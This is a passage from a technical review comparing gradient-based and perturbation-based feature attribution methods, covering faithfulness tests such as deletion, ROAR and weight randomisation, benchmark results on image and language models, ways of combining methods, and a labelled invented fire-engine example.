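A linear model can't represent interactions between features. Testing each interaction separately is impractical for long texts, since 1,000 sentences form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX*, by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), assumes that only a few interactions are large. It uses a pattern from error-correcting codes to choose which sets of features to remove, so it can identify the important interactions from the model's outputs without testing each one. It can handle about 1,000 features, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs.

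*ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), needs only about a tenth as many. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on altered inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. Butler and colleagues found that when a group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually have an effect too, which helps the trees find the larger group. In tests on long inputs, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately.

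The trees may miss interactions that don't follow this pattern. Suppose a model gives a certain answer only if exactly one of two sentences is present. When the analyst removes each sentence at random with probability one half, neither sentence changes the average output on its own, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve the trees' fit.

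## Tests of faithfulness, and which family they favour

Attribution scores are faithful if they reflect what the model uses. This is easy to check in a linear model, because the weights show what each feature contributes. For an ordinary deep network, there are no known contributions to compare the scores with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it.

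Human judgement can't establish whether an attribution map is faithful. A person can outline the dog in the Pomeranian photograph, but the outline shows where the dog is, not whether the network relied on it. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and so would poorly match a hand-drawn outline of the boat.

Most tests therefore change the input or the model and check whether the scores match the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, such as replacing a token with the mask token. The interventions must be valid, and the scores must predict their effects. On this definition, the paper criticises gradient-based methods for measuring local sensitivity and perturbation-based methods for using off-distribution baselines. The first criticism depends on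 the chosen interventions, though, so testing scores by blanking out features favours methods that estimate the effects of removing them.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the analyst ranks the features by score, replaces them with a fill value from the highest score down, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated RISE with both. Researchers who work on text often use a single step of each:

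comprehensiveness = S(x) − S(x without the k highest-scoring tokens)

sufficiency = S(x) − S(the k highest-scoring tokens alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

A deletion test is itself an occlusion experiment. If it uses the same patches and fill value as an occlusion map, the first drop equals the occlusion score of the top-ranked patch, so no other method can do better at that step. Later steps blank out many features together, which single-patch scores don't measure. Take the function

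S(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4·x₃

with all three features equal to 1 and a fill value of zero. Occlusion gives scores of (0, 0, 0.4) and IG gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so they remove the features in different orders.

| Features removed | Output, occlusion's order (x₃, x₁, x₂) | Output, IG's order (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Two | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |
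| Average height of the curve | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Occlusion scores better after one removal, but IG has the smaller area under the whole curve. IG also overtook occlusion in Ancona and colleagues' test with the handwritten zero. Which method scores better can therefore depend on how much of the curve the researcher counts.

A deletion test can also miss an attribution method's mistakes when both use the same fill value. In Yi and colleagues' ptarmigan photograph, occlusion with noise wrongly ranked a patch of background above a patch of the bird. A deletion test with the same noise would score this ranking above one that correctly put the bird first, because covering the background causes the larger drop in the model's output.

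Replacing pixels can lower a network's accuracy by much more than the loss of information explains. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

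### Remove and retrain

This result is the motivation for the test that Hooker and colleagues propose, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"):

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means that the removed pixels contained more of the information.

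They used photographs from ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species. For each ranking, they removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and trained five networks at each level of removal. They also tested a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the model. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after they removed 90 percent of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

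| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The plain gradient, IG and SmoothGrad all did worse than chance. On Food-101, a new network trained on only the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest was almost as accurate as one trained on complete photographs.

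The sign of the scores probably explains part of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed values, so removing the top 90 percent left the pixels with the most negative gradients. The network is also sensitive to pixels with strongly negative gradients, and the remaining tenth may have contained much of the object. When they squared the gradients before ranking, which gives the same order as absolute values, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Saliency maps usually show absolute values, so the result for signed values is less damaging to them than it first appears.

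Squaring alone doesn't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A new network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

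Hooker and colleagues didn't test occlusion. ROAR needs a map for every training image, and covering 196 squares per photograph, one at a time, would take about 250 million model runs for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the much smaller CIFAR-10 and included Extremal Perturbations, a perturbation-based method that searches for the mask that affects the output most. For IG, accuracy didn't drop until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. Extremal Perturbations and Grad-CAM did best. Both produce smooth maps, and the researchers' own method did about as well once they smoothed its maps. The lead of Extremal Perturbations may therefore come from the smoothness of its maps.

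The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. To support the method, they built a data set with 16 features, of which only four contain the signal:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Hooker and colleagues used a dataset with 16 features, where the label depends on whether a hidden variable is positive and only four features depend on that variable. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12, but with retraining it stayed the same until they began to remove the other four. They conclude that only retraining reveals that the ranking is bad.

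But the original model does use the 12 features. All 16 contain the random noise η, which is about ten times as strong as the signal, and the model can subtract this noise by comparing features. Removing the 12 breaks the subtraction and makes the predictions worse, but a new model can learn to cancel the noise with the remaining four. ROAR therefore measures how much a new model can learn from the remaining features, which is useful for selecting features for a data set. Explaining a trained model requires a deletion test, which measures how much that model depends on the removed features.

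### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on what the network learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that looks the same after the weights are randomised can't help anyone find errors in the trained network.

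The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomised. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

For gradient × input and IG, the results depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the absolute scores kept a similar ranking. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The gradient × input and IG maps still showed the digits, especially against a black background.

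Gradient × input makes the digit stand out even in a random network because it multiplies the gradient by the input, so a background pixel of zero scores zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues didn't include occlusion in these experiments, but it has the same weakness when the fill value is zero, because a black pixel then scores zero in any network. A visible digit in such an occlusion map is therefore not evidence that the network learned to recognise it.

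Later researchers found several problems with the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the task. Its images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed the test on a small network and synthetic images.

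Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise passes easily. One common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks already resemble noise, which helps them pass.

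Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should still give the lake a low score. In a ResNet-34, the skip connections carry signals around the randomised layers, and Binder and colleagues found a clear correlation between the class logits before and after randomisation.

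They also compared this test with a deletion-type test that replaced patches with blurred ones. In the deletion-type test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly did better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG, although Guided Backpropagation does poorly in the randomisation test. The randomisation test can therefore detect a map that ignores the weights, but it is a poor way to rank methods whose maps do change.

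### Models with a known answer

Because the correct attribution is usually unknown, some researchers build a model or data set in which they know what matters. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele place several photographs in a grid and control which parts of the grid can influence each class score, so any credit given to a part that cannot influence the score must be wrong.

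Each method's expected result follows from its formula. If a region can't affect the output, the output's derivative with respect to that region is zero at every input, so the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG all give it a score of zero. Occlusion also gives zero, provided the square lies entirely inside the region, because covering it changes nothing. RISE gives the region a positive score because it averages outputs instead of differences. Grad-CAM can also give it a nonzero score, because it applies one weight per filter to the whole response map, including the disconnected part. The test can detect credit given to the disconnected region, but it can't show whether a method divides credit correctly within the connected region.

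Rao and colleagues also compare methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM usually works on a coarse map near the output, while IG usually works on pixels, so comparing their standard versions mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the layer.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, introduces SMERF, a set of synthetic images for which the researchers know the model's reasoning and can make it more or less complicated. They found significant limitations in existing methods. A small formula shows why complicated reasoning is difficult to represent with one score per feature. Suppose that a model looks at object A if a switch is on and at object B if it is off:

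S = switch × A + (1 − switch) × B

If all three features equal 1, the model is looking only at A. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Method | Switch | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IG and SHAP give half the credit to an object that has no effect on this output as long as the switch is on, because they also evaluate the model on inputs where the switch is partly or completely off. Both families therefore include methods that score this case correctly and methods that don't. IG and SHAP fail here, although they handle redundant features better than the methods that pass.

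Researchers can plant a trigger in a network trained on real photographs to create a known answer for testing attribution maps. They add a small pattern to some of the training images and label all of those images as one class, so the network learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears. A map for that class should highlight the pattern. Yang and colleagues' backdoor benchmark uses this idea.

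*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 attribution methods on a network with planted triggers and compared them with simple baselines such as an edge detector. The methods often failed to identify the trigger, even on images that contained it. When the trigger was a small patch, occlusion did better than the edge detector, but most gradient-based methods did not.

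A planted patch is close to the ideal case for occlusion because it is compact, it has no copy elsewhere in the image, and covering it restores the network's original answer. Evidence in ordinary photographs is often spread out and repeated, so success with planted patches may not carry over to them.

### Results on recent image models

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on 1,000 photographs and eight networks, including several kinds of vision transformer. One of its tests, the pointing game, measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel scores about 0.61. The table shows four of the networks, including Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and EfficientViT-B2, which replaces standard attention with a linear version that needs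 less computation.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

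Occlusion beat the saliency map on all eight networks and IG on seven. SmoothGrad beat occlusion on six. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, saliency maps and IG were barely better than picking a pixel at random, although IG did well on ResNet-50. The methods' rankings on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method's success on a convolutional network is weak evidence of how it will do on a transformer.

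The pointing game measures agreement with a person's idea of the object, and it checks only one pixel per map. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of each map fell inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM, which had a perfect pointing-game score on Swin-B, scored 0.51 on this stricter test. They ran it only on gradient-based methods, so it doesn't show how those methods compare with occlusion.

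They also used a faithfulness test similar to Sensitivity-n, but it barely distinguished between the methods. Each random group contained 224 features, less than half a percent of the photograph's pixels, and removing so few scattered pixels may have too little effect.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a deletion test on ViT-B/16 with 565 photographs, scored by the area under the curve for the first 20 percent of the pixels. Its pointing game uses exact outlines instead of boxes. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention layers.

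| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.08 | 0.361 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 0.706 | 1.12 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.855 | 0.10 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.50 | 0.961 | 6.71 |

Kernel SHAP did better than the plain gradient in the deletion test but worse than SmoothGrad and AttnLRP, both of which use backpropagation. It scored highest in the pointing game, partly because it gives every pixel in a super-pixel the same score. When several pixels tie for the highest score, the test counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. Kernel SHAP no longer scored highest when the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random.

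Super-pixels may also have worsened Kernel SHAP's deletion score, because its map does not rank the pixels within each of the 80 regions. The researchers chose the settings in this table for good localisation, not faithfulness, so the deletion scores may not show each method at its best.

### Results on language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied mistakes that small language models make on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and a correct alternative, and explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens of the prompt until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction. The table gives the results for 60 mistakes. CP-LRP is another version of relevance propagation.

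| Method | Wrong token displaced | Average number of tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 100% | 1.7 |
| CP-LRP | 100% | 2.0 |
| Plain gradient | 96.7% | 3.7 |

The plain gradient failed in only two of the 60 cases, so the number of masked tokens is more informative than the failure count. In one example, the model wrote a comma despite an instruction to write a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without commas. The gradient scored words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest, while both versions of relevance propagation highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

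The test is easy to pass, because masking can stop the model from predicting the wrong token without making it predict the right one. It also compares methods within one family. AttnLRP takes a single backward pass and amounts to a modified gradient × input, so its success is evidence that better backpropagation rules help, not that gradient-based methods are better than occlusion.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked the top-ranked tokens in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and combined the results into a single score, where higher is better. On questions about a passage of text, IG scored 61.6 and gradient × input 29.2. On film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words, the scores fell to 11.1 and 1.7. Averaging along a path therefore also helps in a model with eight billion parameters. The paper did not list occlusion among the methods it compared.

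Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, did include occlusion, together with LIME, gradient × input and several other methods. They tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. Their own method is a form of leave-one-out:

score of a token = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

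The method computes the lower probability by averaging over all the tokens that could fill the gap, weighted by how well each fits according to the model. It did better than the other methods, or about as well, in most of the tests, which included deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

This is weak evidence for perturbation-based methods in general. Seven prompts are too few to rank occlusion against gradient × input. The deletion test also replaced tokens with other tokens instead of masking them. The new method computes its scores in a similar way, so the test may have favoured it, just as a test that uses occlusion's own fill value favours occlusion.

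Comparisons on language models can also go wrong because some attribution methods leave more of the prompt in place than others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that keep each token with a probability that depends on its score. If one method gives most tokens a score of 0.9 and another gives most of them 0.1, the first keeps far more of the prompt, so the model is more likely to repeat its answer even if the ranking is poor. The paper corrects for this by making every method keep the same average share of tokens. Some methods were then better at finding a few tokens that were enough for the answer, and others at finding the broader set whose removal hurt it most.

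| Test | Family favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, first steps | Perturbation, especially occlusion with the same fill | The first drop equals an occlusion score |
| Deletion, whole curve | Neither; IG and SHAP have an advantage over occlusion | Later steps remove many features together |
| Remove and retrain | Neither; smooth maps do best | A new network can fill in scattered pixels |
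| Randomised weights | Gradient, especially the plain gradient | Noisy maps count as different, and multiplying by the input preserves its outline |
| Disconnected regions | Neither; gradients, IG and occlusion all pass | A region without influence has no slope and no removal effect |
| Planted patches | Perturbation, especially occlusion | One square can remove the whole trigger |
| Pointing game | Perturbation over saliency maps, but not over SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM | Coarse or smooth maps tend to peak on the object |
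| Masking tokens in language models | No clear result | Most comparisons leave out occlusion, and the one that includes it is very small |

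## Choosing a method and combining the two

Analysts who can only query a model have to use a perturbation-based method. When either type of method would work, the choice depends on the question, the features and the model.

| Consideration | Gradient-based methods suit | Perturbation-based methods suit | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | The analyst has the weights and the model is differentiable | The analyst can only query the model, or it is a tree ensemble | Gradients require a backward pass |
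| Number of features | Thousands or more, such as pixels or neurons | Up to a few hundred, such as table columns, sentences or image patches | One backward pass scores every feature, while removal usually takes a run for each |
| Small changes or removal | "What would a small change do?" | "What would happen without this feature?" | Derivatives measure local sensitivity. IG is the main gradient-based method for removal questions |
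| Natural way to be absent | There is none, as with most photographs | The model can skip a feature, or its training data included blanks | Plain gradients need no fill value, but IG needs a baseline |
| Predictions near certainty | IG, on the log-odds | Any removal method, on the log-odds | Log-odds undo the flattening by the softmax, but the plain gradient can still vanish inside the network |
| Redundancy likely | IG, though it may credit only one of the copies | SHAP, or removal of several features together | Plain gradients and single removals can both give redundant features a score of zero |

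The rows can favour different methods. For a photograph, the number of pixels favours gradients, but a question about removal favours perturbation. The usual compromise is to score patches rather than single pixels. For a credit model made of decision trees, the first two rows favour perturbation. Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP as the default for such models, with missing values filled in from other records. If two columns are correlated for a structural reason, they suggest also discussing the version of SHAP that infers missing values from the remaining columns.

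Nielsen and colleagues hesitate to recommend any method that needs a baseline, because researchers don't agree on which baseline is best. That reasoning would also rule out occlusion and SHAP, leaving mainly methods that measure local sensitivity. It seems better to try several baselines and report how much the scores change.

### SWAG and gradient-based segments

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, combine the gradient with the super-pixels that LIME uses:

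1. Run Guided Backpropagation from the class score to the pixels, and keep the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels.
2. Divide the photograph into about 300 super-pixels.
3. Give each super-pixel the average value of its pixels.

SWAG doesn't remove any part of the image, so its scores still come from a single backward pass. On VGG16 it took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 5.8 for LIME and 13.2 for RISE. In a deletion test on ImageNet, where a lower area under the curve is better, SWAG scored 0.092, LIME 0.105 and RISE 0.116.

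SWAG's advantage depends on Guided Backpropagation. With the plain gradient, the area rose to 0.134 on VGG16, a worse result than LIME's. On ResNet50 it rose from 0.119 to 0.190, about the same as when an edge detector supplied the pixel values. Guided Backpropagation also failed the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. SWAG may therefore locate influential regions well without being a reliable guide to what the network learned.

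Hartley and colleagues also used the gradient to draw the super-pixels, grouping nearby pixels by similar gradient values instead of by similar colour, as the standard algorithm does. When they gave these segments to LIME, its deletion area on VGG16 fell from 0.107 to 0.082. This method combines the two families, since the gradient determines the shape of the segments and removal determines their scores. However, a feature in a flat region has a gradient near zero, so the method may not give it a segment of its own.

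### Score-CAM

Grad-CAM weights each filter's response map by the average gradient of the class score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, argue that these weights can be misleading. In one of their examples, the response map with the highest weight covered an animal's head, but showing the network only that region raised the class score less than showing it either of two regions with lower weights. Their method gets the weights by masking:

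1. Run the photograph through the network and take the response map of every filter in a late layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values to between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the photograph by each map, which darkens the regions where that filter responded weakly.
4. Run the network on every masked photograph and subtract the score of a baseline image from each class score.
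5. Convert the results into weights that add up to 1, add the weighted response maps together and set negative values to zero.

The masks resemble those in RISE, but they follow the network's own filters instead of a random grid. Step 4 takes one run per filter, which is 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) describes the number of runs as the main drawback of such methods, including Ablation-CAM, which sets one filter's response to zero at a time inside the network and uses the drop in the class score as that filter's weight. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines gradient-based and score-based weights.

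Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping the highest-scoring half of the pixels and blanking the rest. The class score fell by an average of 31.5 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for Grad-CAM and 47.0 percent for RISE. This test probably favours Score-CAM, which gets its weights in a similar way, by showing the network only the highlighted part of a photograph. But RISE also works that way and did about the same as Grad-CAM, so the similarity can't explain the whole difference.

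In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the Score-CAM map for the cat highlighted both animals when the weights came directly from the logits, but only the cat when a softmax was applied first. The paper doesn't make clear whether this softmax runs over the classes or over the filters, so implementations may differ.

### Whether averaging removes errors

Another way to combine methods is to average their maps. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose a separate set of weights for every input:

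combined score = ω₁ × score from method 1 + … + ωₖ × score from method k

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The default version chooses the weights that minimise the sum of infidelity and sensitivity. Infidelity is the squared difference between the total score of a random region, here a fifth of the image, and the drop in output when that region is blurred. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. The procedure estimates both from 50 random samples, and finding the best weights is a convex problem.

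Decker and colleagues prove that, for errors such as infidelity,

error of the combination = weighted average of the methods' errors − spread of the methods around the combination

Suppose blurring a region lowers the output by 0.5, and two methods predict drops of 0.3 and 0.7. Each prediction has a squared error of 0.04, but their average is exactly right. If the methods predict 0.7 and 0.9 instead, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, and the average has a squared error of 0.09, which is slightly better than the mean of the two errors, 0.10, but worse than the more accurate method alone. Averaging therefore helps most when the methods err in opposite directions, and it can't remove an error they share.

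Consistent with this, the simple average had worse infidelity than the best single method on all five networks tested. Optimised weights avoid this problem on the samples used to choose them, because the optimisation can give all the weight to one method. They also did better on new samples.

| Measure (lower is better) | Network | Best single method | Simple average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
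| Infidelity | ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.729 |
| Infidelity | DeiT, a vision transformer | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.339 |
| Sensitivity | VGG16 | 0.515 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Sensitivity | MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.536 |

These experiments combined gradient-based maps with Grad-CAM and its relatives, so they don't show what happens when a gradient map and an occlusion map are averaged. Decker and colleagues also took absolute values and rescaled each map to a maximum of 1 before combining them. As a result, a patch that supports the class can look the same as one that counts against it, and the combined score is no longer in units of the model's output.

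The weights varied greatly between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the combined map might be mostly SmoothGrad for one photograph and mostly Grad-CAM for the next. A patch that two methods score 0 and 1 also gets the same average as one that both score 0.5, although only the first shows a disagreement worth investigating.

Averaging is safer when the maps estimate the same quantity, such as LIME runs with different random seeds. It can also help when settings are hard to choose in advance. Decker and colleagues used optimised weights to combine six versions of LIME, which differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they favoured explanations with few features. When the object was small, the versions with few features received more weight. Maps that measure different quantities are more informative shown side by side than averaged.

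### A combined procedure

The following procedure uses a gradient-based map to decide what to remove, then measures the removals directly:

1. **Fix the output.** Use the log-odds of one class for both families.
2. **Compute a map.** Use IG or, if computing time is short, gradient × input. For IG, use one of the fill values from step 4 as the baseline and check that the scores add up to the change in output.
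3. **Group the features** into patches, super-pixels or sentences. Record the sum of the signed scores in each group and the sum of their absolute values.
4. **Occlude** the groups with the highest sums and a random selection of the others, using at least two fill values.
5. **Remove pairs.** Test all pairs of top groups. If a group has a high map score but a small removal effect, pair it with every other group too.
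6. **Report the conflicts** between the map and the removals, and between the fill values.

Step 3 uses both sums because the signed sum estimates the effect of removing the group, while the absolute sum helps identify groups whose positive and negative scores cancel out.

With 196 patches, screening saves little on single removals, because occluding every patch with two fills takes only 392 runs. It saves much more on pairs, since there are 19,110 possible pairs of patches but only 190 among the top 20.

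The screening can miss important groups in flat regions or, with IG, groups that match the baseline. The random groups in step 4 help catch these misses because the analyst chooses them without looking at the map.

Suppose the analyst occludes the top 20 of 196 patches and a random 40 of the remaining 176. If five of the remaining patches matter, the random selection has a 73 percent chance of including at least one. If only one matters, the chance is 23 percent. Random selection is therefore more useful for detecting frequent screening failures than for finding a single missed patch. If none of the 40 has an effect, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that at most 11 of the 176 would have one. If several of the 40 have an effect, it is better to occlude every patch.

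Another option is to divide all 176 patches into 11 random sets of 16 and occlude one set at a time. This takes 11 runs per fill, but occluding more of the image at once can increase missingness bias, and opposite effects within a set may cancel out.

### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a fire engine. The network and all the numbers in this example are invented. The photograph has six segments, and the network's log-odds for "fire engine" are

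−2.5 + 3·min(1, L) + 4·max(F, S) + 1.5·W + 0.01·sin(50πR)

Each letter stands for how strongly one segment shows its typical pattern: L for the ladder, F for the word "FIRE" on the front, S for the same word on the side, W for the wheels and R for the road. In this photograph L = 2, S = 0.9 and the others are 1. The log-odds are 6.0, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8 percent.

The sixth segment, the sky, has no effect in an ordinary photograph. A grey fill reduces a segment's strength to zero, and a blur reduces it to a tenth. A grey square on the sky also lowers the log-odds by 1.2, because the network responds to the square's sharp edges.

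| Segment | Gradient × input | IG, zero baseline | Drop with grey | Drop with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front lettering | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Road | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Ladder | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Side lettering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The analyst screens the segments with gradient × input, which ranks the front lettering, the road and the wheels highest. The random selection adds the ladder and the sky.

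The ladder has a gradient of zero but the largest removal effect. Both fills produce a large drop, so the model is probably not just reacting to one particular fill. The analyst suspects saturation and computes IG, which gives the ladder 3.0. The sky also has a gradient of zero, but replacing it with grey produces a drop while blurring it does not. This suggests that the model is reacting to the fill, and a third fill would be a good next check.

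The front lettering shows the reverse pattern. It has the highest gradient score, but removing it lowers the log-odds by only 0.4. The analyst therefore removes it together with each of the other segments in turn. Removing both pieces of lettering lowers the log-odds by 4.0, although the separate drops add up to only 0.4, so either piece can substitute for the other.

Testing only pairs of top-scoring segments would have missed this, because the side lettering scores zero in all four columns even though the network uses it.

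The road also has a high gradient score and no effect when removed alone, but removing it together with another segment doesn't increase the drop. Its gradient comes from a tiny fluctuation in the function, and IG gives it a score of zero.

Removing either the ladder or all the lettering doesn't change the network's answer. The probability is 95 percent without the ladder and 88 percent without the lettering. Removing both lowers it to 27 percent, a relationship that a single heatmap can't show.

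### What a disagreement suggests

The analyst should rule out simpler causes before treating a disagreement between the two methods as evidence about the model. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same features, then comparing their baselines and what each treats as a missing feature. The analyst should then rerun each method with more samples or steps to estimate its approximation error.

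| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Map near zero, drop with every fill | Saturation, or gradients that cancel out | Compute IG with another baseline, and occlude more groups |
| Map near zero, drop with one fill only | Reaction to the fill | Try a third fill, or one that the model saw in training |
| Map high, no drop alone, large drop with a partner | Redundancy | Score the partners as one group |
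| Map high, no drop with any partner | Noisy gradient, or a feature that already resembles the fill | Compute SmoothGrad, and try a very different fill |
| Map and drop have opposite signs | The output rises and falls as the feature changes | Change the feature gradually and plot the output |
| Map and drop both near zero | Unused feature, or one of several copies | Remove all such groups together |

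Schlegel and Hänsch compared their flood maps across fills by measuring how far the high scores lay from the water's edge, and on which side. They consider an explanation more credible when maps made with different fills highlight the same structures, and they warn against choosing a favourable map when the maps differ. They also point out that methods can agree closely and all be wrong, as with the side lettering.

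It also helps to compute the map for the runner-up class and compare it with the map for the predicted class. Nielsen and colleagues show examples in which most of seven methods produced similar maps regardless of the class being explained. Grad-CAM was the exception. A map that looks the same for either class can't show why the network chose one over the other. The comparison requires signed scores. With only two classes, the log-odds of one are the negative of the other's, so maps of their absolute gradients are identical even when nothing is wrong with the method.

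People can manipulate both kinds of map, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a map alone when the model's owner has an interest in the result.

### What a published attribution should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. The last column applies the checklist to the invented fire engine example.

| Item | What to state | In the example |
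|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, its training and the output explained | Log-odds of "fire engine" for one photograph |
| 2 | Features, grouping and any changes for display | Six segments, signed scores, no rescaling |
| 3 | Baseline | Zero strength for IG |
| 4 | What counts as a missing feature | Grey fill and blur |
| 5 | Path, or which sets of features were removed | Straight path; five single removals; pairs |
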